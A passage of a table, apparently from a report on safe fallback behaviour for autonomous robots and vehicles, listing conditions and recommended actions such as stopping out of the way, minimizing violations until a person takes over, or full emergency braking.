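| Yes | Either | No | Either | Stop where the agent blocks nobody, and plan for many agents stopping at once | Evidence: the San Francisco blackout that Waymo and Fortune describe |
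| No | Yes | Yes | Either | Minimize violation until the person takes over | Argument |
| No | Yes | No | Proven | Minimize violation, or use an agreed price if the harm is minor | Argument, from the robot and car calculations |
| No | Yes | No | Uncertain | Minimize violation and relax nothing | Argument: the lowest-cost policy meets any feasible budget |
| No | No | Either | Either | Follow a fixed emergency rule, such as full braking, and hand over if there is time | Argument for the rule; evidence from Recovery RL that a learned backup can fail |
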